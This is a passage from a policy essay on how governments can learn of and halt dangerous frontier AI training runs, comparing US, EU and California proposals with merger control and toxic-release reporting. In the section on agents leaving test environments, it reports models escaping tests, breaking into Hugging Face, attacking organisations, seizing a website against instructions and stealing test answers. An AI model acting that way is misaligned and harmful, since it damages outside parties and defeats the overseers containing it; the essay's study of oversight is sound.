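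OpenAI has not explained exactly what the three did wrong, so outsiders can't judge whether they broke a reasonable rule. METR had already published a detailed report on the attack in late August, so the firings didn't stop that investigation, but they are more likely to affect the next one. Evaluators often learn where to look from the people who built the model, and those people may now say less, even if OpenAI's account is accurate. The researchers feared that how OpenAI communicated about the firings had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

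### The people who would read the reports

BIS had some relevant experience. It regularly surveys American industries, often at the request of the armed forces or other agencies, and it knows how to handle commercial secrets. But those surveys usually cover employment, supply chains, finances and research spending. Judging whether a red team tried hard enough to get a model's help with a pathogen is a different skill, and the proposal didn't specify who at BIS would do it or how BIS would consult the government's biologists.

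CAISI has more of the technical skill but no right to demand anything. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, which takes the figure from the government's announcement. That is a respectable number for a small body, but it doesn't measure how thorough the evaluations were.

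ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. A single training run of 10^26 operations costs far more than that. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and in November the head of its parent institute was still running CAISI as acting director.

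The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and new supervisors. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. Supporters think this could bring the centre more money and attention, while critics worry that officials might soften its findings to suit the industry. Outsiders will struggle to tell which is happening, because the centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Congress began asking why in August.

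Parts of the testing also rely on private companies. In October, Scale AI worked with the centre to publish DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). A government with few chemists who also understand AI can gain a lot from such help. But Scale is an awkward choice of independent judge because Meta, which trains frontier models, bought nearly half of the company in 2025.

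European regulators have the right to receive reports and the power to test models, but their evaluation team is small. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office's enforcement powers began in August, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). It can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

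Suppose a careful review of one model takes four people six weeks, or 24 person-weeks. If all 36 staff did nothing else for 44 weeks a year, they could review 66 models. With only a third of their time, they could review 22. The tens of models that Bertuzzi reported were nearing the European threshold could easily overwhelm the unit. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase the staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech report on their open letter. If they also spent a third of their time on reviews, 160 people could review about 98 models a year.

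The Commission has apparently not published how many notifications it has received. It says only that the AI Office has been receiving information since August 2025 and prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues (European Commission). In March, an official told Bertuzzi (2026) that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but that larger ones had hesitated to share information. This is a discouraging sign because the larger companies are the most likely to train a dangerous model first, although the office could not yet punish anyone.

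In California, the summaries go to an agency that mainly handles wildfires, earthquakes and floods. It has experience sorting urgent reports from routine ones, but not evaluating language models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, and that how incident information is sorted is one of the early choices that will shape how the law works. Michael Chen, who contributed to the paper, has since joined the agency, so it has at least begun to acquire the expertise it needs.

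OpenAI proposed a stricter American system in June 2026. CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block one, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed a deadline. Khan (2026) concluded in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, that such a gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The same reasoning applies to reports, which can go unread. In the example above, if 100 reported models produced about 11 worrying results and the testers could examine only five, the government would get less than half the benefit of the reports.

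Khan also doubts that agencies could pool what they know. American intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories have expertise that no AI company can match, but using it to evaluate models requires security clearances and data-sharing arrangements that, in her view, don't yet exist in usable form. An official at Commerce might have a worrying test result that only someone in another department could interpret, and that person might not be allowed to read it.

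### Whether officials could receive too many reports

Banks have to tell the government about transactions that look like money laundering, and the results are a warning about reporting requirements in general. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million of these suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts explained how fines can make these reports less useful. A bank risks a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal, but loses little by reporting a harmless one. As fines rise, it reports transactions that are less and less suspicious. In the extreme case it reports every transaction, so investigators can't use the reports to identify the suspicious ones.

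Suppose an agency can investigate 1,000 reports a year and picks them at random. If banks file 2,000 reports and 200 of them involve laundering, the agency finds about 100 cases. If higher fines push banks to file 20,000 reports, 300 of which involve laundering, the agency finds only about 15 cases, even though the banks have reported more of them.

A reporting rule for training runs should mostly avoid sending officials more reports than they can read. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies would exceed its thresholds, so it would have received at most 60 quarterly notices a year. One official could read them all in a few days. The threshold for a run is also a number, 10^26 operations, so a company doesn't have to judge whether a run is suspicious and has no reason to report smaller runs just to be safe. Even if the number of models grows to the few hundred that Epoch AI forecasts,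 officials will receive far fewer reports than banks send.

Important findings could instead get lost within each report. If 15 companies each answered BIS's questions with 500 pages every quarter, officials would receive 30,000 pages a year, and one alarming test result could be in an appendix. A company that wanted to comply without drawing attention to the result might prefer this to leaving it out. BIS could have prevented much of this problem by asking for results in a standard form, with the number of attempts, the number of successes and the testers' qualifications near the top.

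Incident reports are closer to the bank example because the developer has to judge whether an event counts. California is now more likely to receive too few reports than too many, as the Hugging Face attack showed. If lawmakers respond by widening the definition of a critical safety incident and raising the fines sharply, developers may start to report every minor misstep by an AI agent. A good definition is hard to write. Khan points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

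Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. Neither makes much sense for 15 companies when the greater danger is that they report too little, but the reasoning behind both still applies. Officials could ask for a short report on minor incidents and a full one only when they want to know more.

### Keeping the information secret

Companies have good reason to worry that the information they report will leak. A leaked notice of a run's size and date would mostly help competitors. A leaked description of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief plan how to steal them, and a full red-team report might include the exact wording that defeats a safeguard.

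The BIS proposal gave companies' answers fairly strong legal protection. Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish or disclose the answers unless the president decides that keeping them secret would harm national defence, and it makes wilful disclosure a crime. California exempts the internal-use summaries from its public records law. The European Commission must respect trade secrets even when it publishes its list of models with systemic risk.

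Such rules deter officials from leaking but don't stop hackers. In 2023, hackers based in China broke into email accounts at several American agencies, including the account of the Commerce Secretary, whose department contains BIS. Under the proposal, companies would have reported their training runs to the same department by email. BIS had asked for suggestions, so a final rule might have used a safer method.

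The companies are already targets, so a government database adds to the danger mainly by putting every company's answers in one place. That is a good reason to collect short notices routinely and sensitive details only when officials have a use for them.

Secrecy can also make it harder for the government to check what developers report. Khan observes that under OpenAI's proposal, a developer would write its own public safety report and decide what to black out. She recommends that it also file an unredacted version confidentially with a regulator, so that someone can check whether the public version is complete. The government would then hold more sensitive material. Officials could instead read the most dangerous details on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions. That would leave less sensitive material in government hands to be stolen, but officials would have to trust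 the company to show them the same file on the next visit, unless they kept a cryptographic fingerprint of it, like those proposed for checking training runs.

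## What a government can do after a report, and whether it can act in time

An official who reads a report and decides that a model is dangerous still needs a legal way to stop someone from training, using or releasing it. The calculation above put the chance of timely and effective action at 0.3, the lowest of its four probabilities. For a large American training run today, the chance may well be lower, because no federal law clearly lets anyone order a developer to stop.

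### What the existing laws allow

The part of the Defense Production Act that BIS relied on only lets the government collect information. A stronger part lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and make companies put defence contracts ahead of other work. A president could perhaps use it to turn a company's cluster over to military work, which would also interrupt any training run on it. But Congress granted this power to secure production, and a court would probably be sceptical of a president who used it to stop a training run.

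The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions during an emergency, but the threat must come wholly or largely from abroad. The Act could cover a foreign company renting American chips, but it is a poor fit for an American company training a model in Texas. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Act does not authorise tariffs. An anonymous commenter on the AI Futures Project blog points out that the Court held the lack of any earlier such use against the government, and that no president has used either Act to slow down a technology. The comment is weak authority, but its legal point seems right.

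Export controls are quicker to use. BIS can require a licence by sending one company a letter, as it did with Nvidia in 2022. It could use this power to stop a developer from sending chips or model weights abroad, but the developer could still train and use the model at home.

Under President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, the government asks developers for up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. Developers can refuse, and those that agree don't have to wait for the results or change anything because of them. California's SB 53 lets the attorney general seek penalties from a company that violates the law, but it doesn't let the state halt a training run or withdraw a model because the model is dangerous.

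The European Commission has the strongest powers now in force. The AI Act sets them out in three steps:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the provider.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself, either because the documents were insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the source code.
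3. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk that an evaluation has shown to be serious, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply with these demands. But Article 93 doesn't mention stopping a training run, and a company can only withdraw or recall a model that is already on the market. The Commission might argue that pausing training is a way to reduce a serious risk. But it would first need an evaluation that found the risk, and there is little to evaluate early in a run.

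### How long a run takes

A cluster exactly at BIS's reporting threshold, running at 40% utilisation, would complete 10^26 operations in

10^26 ÷ (10^20 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

BIS proposed requiring notices every three months. Suppose a company decided on April 16, the day after a notice was due, to start such a run immediately. The run would finish on May 15, but the company wouldn't have to report it until July 15. If BIS took two weeks to send its questions and the company took the full 30 days to answer, officials would get the answers around August 28, 105 days after training ended.

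This is close to the worst case. Companies rarely decide suddenly to spend $140 million on computing, and the notices had to cover runs planned for the next six months, so most large runs would have appeared in an earlier notice. A late decision is more likely when a company already has the chips running, for example, if it keeps training a model that it had meant to stop at 9 × 10^25 operations.

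Many large runs take longer than 29 days. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took a little under two months on about 2,000 chips, and outside estimates for GPT-4 are around three months. But the duration depends as much on the hardware as on the model. A cluster three times as fast would finish 10^26 operations in ten days rather than 29, and 10^27 operations in about 96 days.

Evaluations take weeks too. METR had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 before its release in 2025, and the June order allows up to 30 days. If officials wait for a run of 10^26 operations to end and then test the model for 30 days, the company has time to train another model of the same size before the tests end.

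How much a delay matters depends on how soon the harm might come. If harm is equally likely on every day after training ends and takes M days on average, the chance that it has not happened after T days is e^(−T/M). The table applies this formula to two made-up values of M, and assumes that officials have the power to issue an order and that the order works.

| When officials issue the order | Days after training ends | Still in time if harm takes 180 days on average | Still in time if it takes 30 days |
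|---|---|---|---|
| On the last day of training | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| After 30 days of tests | 30 | 85% | 37% |
| After the late BIS answers and 30 days of tests | 135 | 47% | 1% |

The slower case might describe misuse by customers, who need time to get the model and work out what it can do for them. A danger that arises inside the company could be much closer to the faster case.

### Internal use before release

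A check just before release can now come too late, because a model can do serious harm before customers have it. Developers now use new models internally first, to write software, run experiments and help build the next model. Thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist. A model with access to the company's computers can also do damage there, or reach other organisations through them.

In the earlier example, a company finished training in May and released the model in October. If it gave the government the full 30 days under the June order, testers would start in September, after staff had been using the model for about four months. The testers might still prevent misuse by the public, but they would be too late to prevent anything that went wrong over the summer. If the company never released the model, there would be no release date from which to count the 30 days.

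Officials have less to examine if they check earlier. Before training starts, they have only the training plan and the number of operations it calls for. Halfway through, they could test a saved copy of the model, and finding a dangerous ability would be a good reason to intervene. Finding none would offer only limited reassurance, because the model might still acquire one in the second half of the run or during fine-tuning. So officials probably need more than one check, with the most thorough one between the end of training and the start of wide internal use.

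### The agents that left their test environments

Regulators had several real cases to deal with in 2026. In the two best known, models escaped during testing. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet and attacked three organisations. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) describes a May incident in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored their instructions and took control of a German website.

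Regulators seem to have learned of these cases mostly from the companies. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack and announced it publicly, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026). By September the Commission also had an incident report from OpenAI about the German website. A notice of a training run would not have revealed any of this; at most, officials would have known that the models existed and whom to call.

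The Commission has so far responded by asking questions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, reports that the AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU.

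In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. By then it had held its enforcement powers for about four months, long enough for four consecutive 29-day runs. This is the only example of how fast the Commission uses these powers, and it did not act fast. The comparison with the runs is a little unfair, since the attacks were over and officials had less reason to hurry than they would with a danger still in progress.

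### Whether research is exempt

The companies' best defence in Europe may be Article 2 of the AI Act, which exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) calls the inquiry the first enforcement test of the rules, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents.

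People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The law offers some support for this reading. Article 55 requires providers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks that stem from development as well as from sale and use. Article 2's exemption for testing also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were real-world systems. The companies can answer that they set up closed tests, that they never meant to test on outsiders, and that Article 2 explicitly exempts testing. Their argument is weaker for any model that was already on sale when the incident happened.

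Herbosch argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack under the Act but that companies may not have to report future incidents. This is probably because Article 3 defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. If a model escaped from a test and looked around without doing any damage, the company might not have to report it. Officials would want to know about such a case more than almost any other, because they would still have time to act.

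If the Commission loses this argument, it will have to wait until a model is on the market before it can use most of its powers. It will still receive notice of large runs under Article 52, at least from companies that plan to sell in Europe.

### How merger control joins notice to a power

American merger law is an example of a notice requirement backed by a waiting period and a power to sue. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a merger above a certain size, now about $130 million, must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, normally for 30 days. If officials are worried, they can demand more documents, which extends the wait until 30 days after the companies supply them. To block the merger for good, the government has to persuade a judge.

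Before the Act, officials often learned of a merger after it had happened and then spent years trying to separate the two companies. The waiting period gives them a chance to sue before the companies merge.

In 2001 Congress raised the minimum size for merger notification to $50 million, which exempted many deals. Officials could still sue to stop an exempt merger that would harm competition. Thomas Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) found that enforcement against the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and that newly exempt mergers between competitors rose sharply. Mergers that still required notice did not rise in the same way, so a general merger boom probably doesn't explain the increase.

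Wollmann's result is good evidence that a power to intervene does little if the government isn't notified. In the US in 2024, BIS wanted companies to report training runs, but the reports would not have come with any power to intervene. Wollmann's study doesn't show how well notice works by itself, because every merger that companies reported also came with a waiting period and the threat of a lawsuit.

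A similar rule for AI might limit a company to testing a new model for the first 30 days after training. During that time, officials would run their own tests, ask for more information if the results were worrying, and go to court if they wanted to hold the model back longer. A company that trains two frontier models a year would lose up to 60 days of internal use. The rule would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the models involved escaped from a test, which the rule would still allow.

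The comparison is also too optimistic because a court can order a merged company to sell a factory, but nobody can get back weights that thieves have copied.

### The FRONTIER Act

Among bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed emergency power. Its sponsors introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Under the text in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This would let the government halt a training run that is still under way, which no current American law clearly allows.

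An order would go through these stages:

- On day 0, the Secretary serves a provisional order on the company, and it takes effect at once. The company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too close.
- By day 10, the company can ask for a hearing.
- By day 40 at the latest, the Secretary decides the company's case, and has to show that the evidence supports the order.
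- On day 45, the provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one, which requires a full written finding.
- A final order lasts up to 90 days, so the two together could hold a model back until day 135. The Secretary can renew it on the basis of a new finding.

No court could block a provisional order before the final one, except on constitutional grounds. A violation would cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful one could bring up to ten years in prison. The order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company couldn't avoid the order by making a small change or distilling a copy.

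The weak point is how the Secretary would find out about a dangerous run, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no duty to announce a training run. All frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large ones would also have to register and send a summary of the risks of internal use every three months. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development, would also have to hire a licensed evaluator. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. With other developers, the government could have the power to stop a dangerous run without knowing that it was happening.

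The standard for an order is also high. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do, as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. For an emergency order, the risk must be present or impending. A notice that a company is training with 10^26 operations would fall far short of proving such a risk.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, reads the definition of a critical safety incident as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, even if nobody is hurt. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours. The report probably could not have led to an emergency order, because models stealing the answers to a test do not obviously threaten 50 lives. The commentary sums this up as "we can see a lot, but still only act on large events". After the attack, Representative Suhas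 Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised or political orders. But it would rule out using the export letter or the Defense Production Act for the same purpose, so if the Secretary were slow or unwilling to act, the government could have no other way to restrict the model.

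### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic has made three proposals in 2026, and they differ considerably in what they would let a government do after a report. The June proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments, with penalties based on a company's worldwide revenue that rise with repeated violations. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research and development spending. Because these powers covered deployment, they offered little protection against dangers that arise during training.

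Under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, the government could have blocked a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Requiring a judge's approval helps prevent abuse, but a court case takes time, whereas the Secretary's provisional order under the FRONTIER Act takes effect the day it arrives.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed five principles for a federal law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

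- Companies would complete a risk assessment each time they begin to train a frontier model or to use one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would have to test these models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release.
- Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A much more capable model could not help to improve later models until a waiting period had passed.
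- The law would also moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Together, the risk assessment and the power to block would come close to merger control, if officials receive the assessment when training begins. Amodei proposes sharing key sensitive information with "independent evaluators and/or regulators". An evaluator inside the company would know about a run immediately, but only the government could stop it.

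Amodei suggests starting with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which is long enough for a 30-day evaluation and some debate about the results. The waiting period restricts only one kind of internal use, so an agent could still escape while doing other work.

### California's SB 27

Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 7, 2026. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes it as an attempt to slow AI development and manage its risks better. Large developers would publish monthly reports showing how they divide their computing among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The bill would also limit the share of computing they may use for research and development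 on frontier models, but the percentage is still blank.

Suppose the cap were 50%. The company in the earlier example had 262 million chip-hours in six months. It used 104 million for its declared run and, say, 20 million for experiments, which comes to 47%. Another run of 10^26 operations would take 69 million more and bring the share to 74%. Officials could see from the numbers alone that the company had broken the law. They would not have to decide whether either model was dangerous, which is the hardest step for officials and one that the other proposals depend on. But the cap would restrain harmless research as much as dangerous research.

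The bill would also impose a waiting period, its length again left blank, after a developer last changes a model's weights. During that period, the developer could train and evaluate the model further, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to speed up frontier research. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the cap and the waiting period would start on April 1, 2027, and from July the Office of Emergency Services could add other limits on the pace of development.

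A companion bill, AB 1, would strengthen SB 53. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of both bills by a blogger who follows AI policy closely, AB 1 would put evaluators inside the companies, add real enforcement, and lower the threshold to 10^25. The bill also has a section on emergency shutdowns.

The table compares the main arrangements with merger control.

| Arrangement | What officials receive, and when | Compulsory wait | Power to stop |
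|---|---|---|---|
| US merger law | Notice before the merger | 30 days, longer if officials ask for more | Can sue to block it |
| BIS proposal, 2024 | Notice of runs every quarter | None | None |
| EU AI Act | Notice within two weeks of knowing a run will cross 10^25 | None | Can restrict or recall a model on the market |
| US order, June 2026 | Up to 30 days' access before release, if the developer agrees | None | None |
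| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports within 72 hours; internal-use summaries every quarter | None | Emergency orders, including during training |
| Amodei's principles | Risk assessment when training or internal use begins, if shared with regulators | 60 to 90 days before the model helps improve others | Can block training, internal use or release |
| California SB 27 | Monthly reports on the use of computing | Length not yet set | Cap on research computing, with other limits possible |

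### Who would benefit from the new powers

Some critics think the leading companies want these rules in order to protect themselves. When Anthropic published its June proposals, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the company would be accused of trying to lock in its dominance. David Sacks, who had attacked the threshold in Anthropic's draft bill, called Amodei's November principles "regulatory capture". CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also endorsed compulsory outside reviews.

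Suspicion is reasonable when companies ask to be regulated. Anthropic has already begun its own 14-day waiting period, so it would need to change less than its rivals under a law requiring one. A company that helps write the standards for evaluators may also end up with standards that suit it.

But most of the details weigh against this accusation. The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties apply to developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI development, and SB 27's cap applies only to those that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. Mowshowitz argues that the California bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. A waiting period does the most harm to the company with the best unreleased model, because it gives competitors time to catch up. The accusation is more persuasive against a low threshold with expensive paperwork than against a power to stop the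 largest runs.

### Whether the proposals are too weak or too late

Other critics want stronger measures. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group complaining that an earlier federal draft by Representatives Trahan and Jay Obernolte did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports Amodei's testing rules and the power to block, but expects disputes over when to use it, because nobody can yet measure the risks well. In the AI Futures Project's model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's decision to delay its next large training run by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research continues. These figures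 depend on a speculative model with very wide uncertainty. The difference between the two estimates is more believable than either number, and it suggests that stopping one reported run may achieve much less than it appears to if the developer can continue its other work.

Lifland and colleagues like SB 27 but worry about its exemption for models below 10^25 operations. A developer could do its research with a newly trained smaller model, which may soon be better than the older, larger ones that have finished their waiting period. The bill also lets each company choose how to measure its computing, so a company with several types of chip could pick the method that makes its research share look smallest. Independent checks of the reports would not start until October 1, 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect, and the regulator could not audit the reports itself before then. In the example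 above, the company could stay under the cap during those 18 months by describing its second run as safety work.

The timetable may be the more serious problem. One of the group's forecasters gives about even odds that AI will be able to fully automate AI research by May 2027, and the others' median dates are later that year. If these forecasts are roughly right, a cap that starts in April might come just in time, but verification in late 2028 would be far too late.

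Congress may take longer still. If the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed when the new Congress begins on January 3, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto AI regulation, and that supporters would need enough votes to override the veto. A federal law could also undo part of what California is attempting. Newsweek notes that the Great American AI Act, as drafted, could conflict with some of the state's proposed rules on testing and controlling AI development. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. A cap on computing doesn't clearly belong to any of those categories, so companies and the state would probably argue in court over whether the act overrides it.

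## How reporting may change developers' conduct without a government order

A reporting rule may make training runs safer even where officials have no power to stop them, because developers may take more care if they know they will have to describe what they did. Heim and Koessler expected the 2023 US executive order to push companies to test their models and protect the weights, since a company with nothing to report would look negligent.

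### Pressure from officials, from the public and from inside

Heim and Koessler describe pressure from officials. It can work even if companies' answers stay secret, as they did under the BIS survey, because a company doesn't want awkward questions from an agency it will deal with again. But it works only if someone at the agency reads the answers and can tell a thorough test from a token one.

Customers, investors, journalists and most employees can react only to what a company publishes. SB 53 relies partly on their reactions, since it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. A bank choosing between two models could pick the better-tested one, and an engineer who reads their employer's public promise may notice that the company is breaking it.

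Filling in a report can also lead a company to find and fix problems itself. Suppose a form asks how many people can copy the model's weights. If nobody knows, someone has to find out, and might discover that 400 people can when only 30 need to. The company may then restrict access without outside pressure, even if the report is never published and no official reads it.

All three effects depend on what developers must report. A European notification consists mainly of an estimate of training compute. Companies boast about the size of their training runs, so disclosing this figure is unlikely to embarrass them. The estimate may still help a little, because a company that works out its total compute before training can arrange stronger security before the model's weights exist.

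### The Toxics Release Inventory

The best-studied attempt to change companies' conduct through reporting is the US Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 2,000 people. Each year, factories with ten or more full-time employees must report how much they release of any listed chemical if they make or process more than 25,000 pounds of it a year, or otherwise use more than 10,000 pounds. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures, but the inventory sets no limit on releases. More than 21,000 sites reported for 2023, according to the EPA.

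Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and the EPA called the programme one of the country's most cost-effective tools for protecting health and the environment. Economists have since questioned how much of the fall was real and how much of it the inventory caused.

Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, studied what happens when a factory drops below the reporting threshold for a chemical. Its releases of that chemical then vanish from the data, although they may continue. Massachusetts is a good place to study this because it also makes factories report how much of each chemical they use, and asks those that stop reporting to explain why. About two-thirds of the explanations were that the factory still used the chemical, but below the threshold.

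Nobody knows how much these factories went on releasing, so the estimated fall depends on what one assumes about them.

| Assumption about factories that dropped below the threshold | Fall in on-site releases in Massachusetts, 1990 to 1999 |
|---|---|
| They released nothing | 76% |
| Their releases kept shrinking at the usual rate | 68% |
| They released as much every year as in their last report | 43% |

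In the worst case, then, about 33 of the 76 percentage points did not reflect a real decline. Bennear puts this share at up to 40% of the reported decline. The middle row is more plausible, since a factory that uses less of a chemical will usually release less of it. Even in the last row, releases fell a great deal. Comparisons between factories were distorted more. When Bennear sorted factories into four equal groups by their releases, up to 45% of them could have been in the wrong group, so the public could easily have blamed the wrong factory.

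The cause of the real part of the fall is harder to establish, because nobody had recorded these releases before the inventory began. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) found that oil refineries had become much cleaner, and not by switching to unlisted chemicals. But much of the improvement was a by-product of ordinary regulation, because the equipment refineries were installing to meet legal limits on other air pollutants also removed toxic chemicals.

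Bui also questioned the evidence for pressure from investors. Earlier studies had found that the shares of heavy polluters fell when the EPA published the figures. But the figures for every company come out on the same day, so other news that moves an industry's shares that day can look like a reaction to the inventory. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant effect on oil companies' share prices. Bui thought the most likely way the inventory itself had reduced pollution was that state and local governments used the data to regulate more strictly. Refineries in states with their own targets for cutting toxic releases did release less for their size.

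Refineries are only one industry, and consumer brands may care more about their reputations. But if Bui is right that the inventory worked largely because it helped governments to act, it is weak evidence that reporting works without government action.

Some evidence suggests that pressure from inside a company helps. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* found that the Pollution Prevention Act of 1990, which added questions about how factories were reducing waste, had a significant effect on toxic releases. State programmes that made prevention cheaper also helped. Programmes that helped regulators monitor factories could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether the regulators could check the figures. If nobody checks them, reported releases may fall even when actual releases do not.

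### How far the comparison holds for AI

The inventory of factories' chemical releases measures something close to harm. Some chemicals are far more dangerous per pound than others, but a factory that releases less of everything is almost certainly safer. Training compute is a much looser guide to danger, and the rules are not meant to reduce it. Any useful pressure on developers would have to come from what they report about their tests and security, which is harder to reduce to a single number that newspapers can rank.

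In Bui's study, reporting most likely reduced pollution because state governments could see the figures and tighten their rules. The BIS proposal would also have ruled out this kind of state response. BIS would have kept companies' answers confidential, so California could not have used them to write SB 53 or to decide which developers to question.

Bennear's warning about thresholds applies to AI, though the remedy may be easier. Officials can't investigate every site that stops reporting when they oversee 21,000, but with about 15 companies, an official could call each one that reported a large run last year and none this year.

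### What AI companies have changed so far

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so there is little evidence so far of how these laws change developers' conduct. Their effect is also hard to separate from what companies were already doing. Twelve developers published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, where companies had promised governments that they would. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what these documents share, including plans for when to test models, who oversees compliance and how to update the policy.

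California's legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" (quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026, a dataset of compliance cases). CSIS likewise found that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that resembled existing industry practice. The fact that leading companies published frameworks in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that the law changed their conduct.

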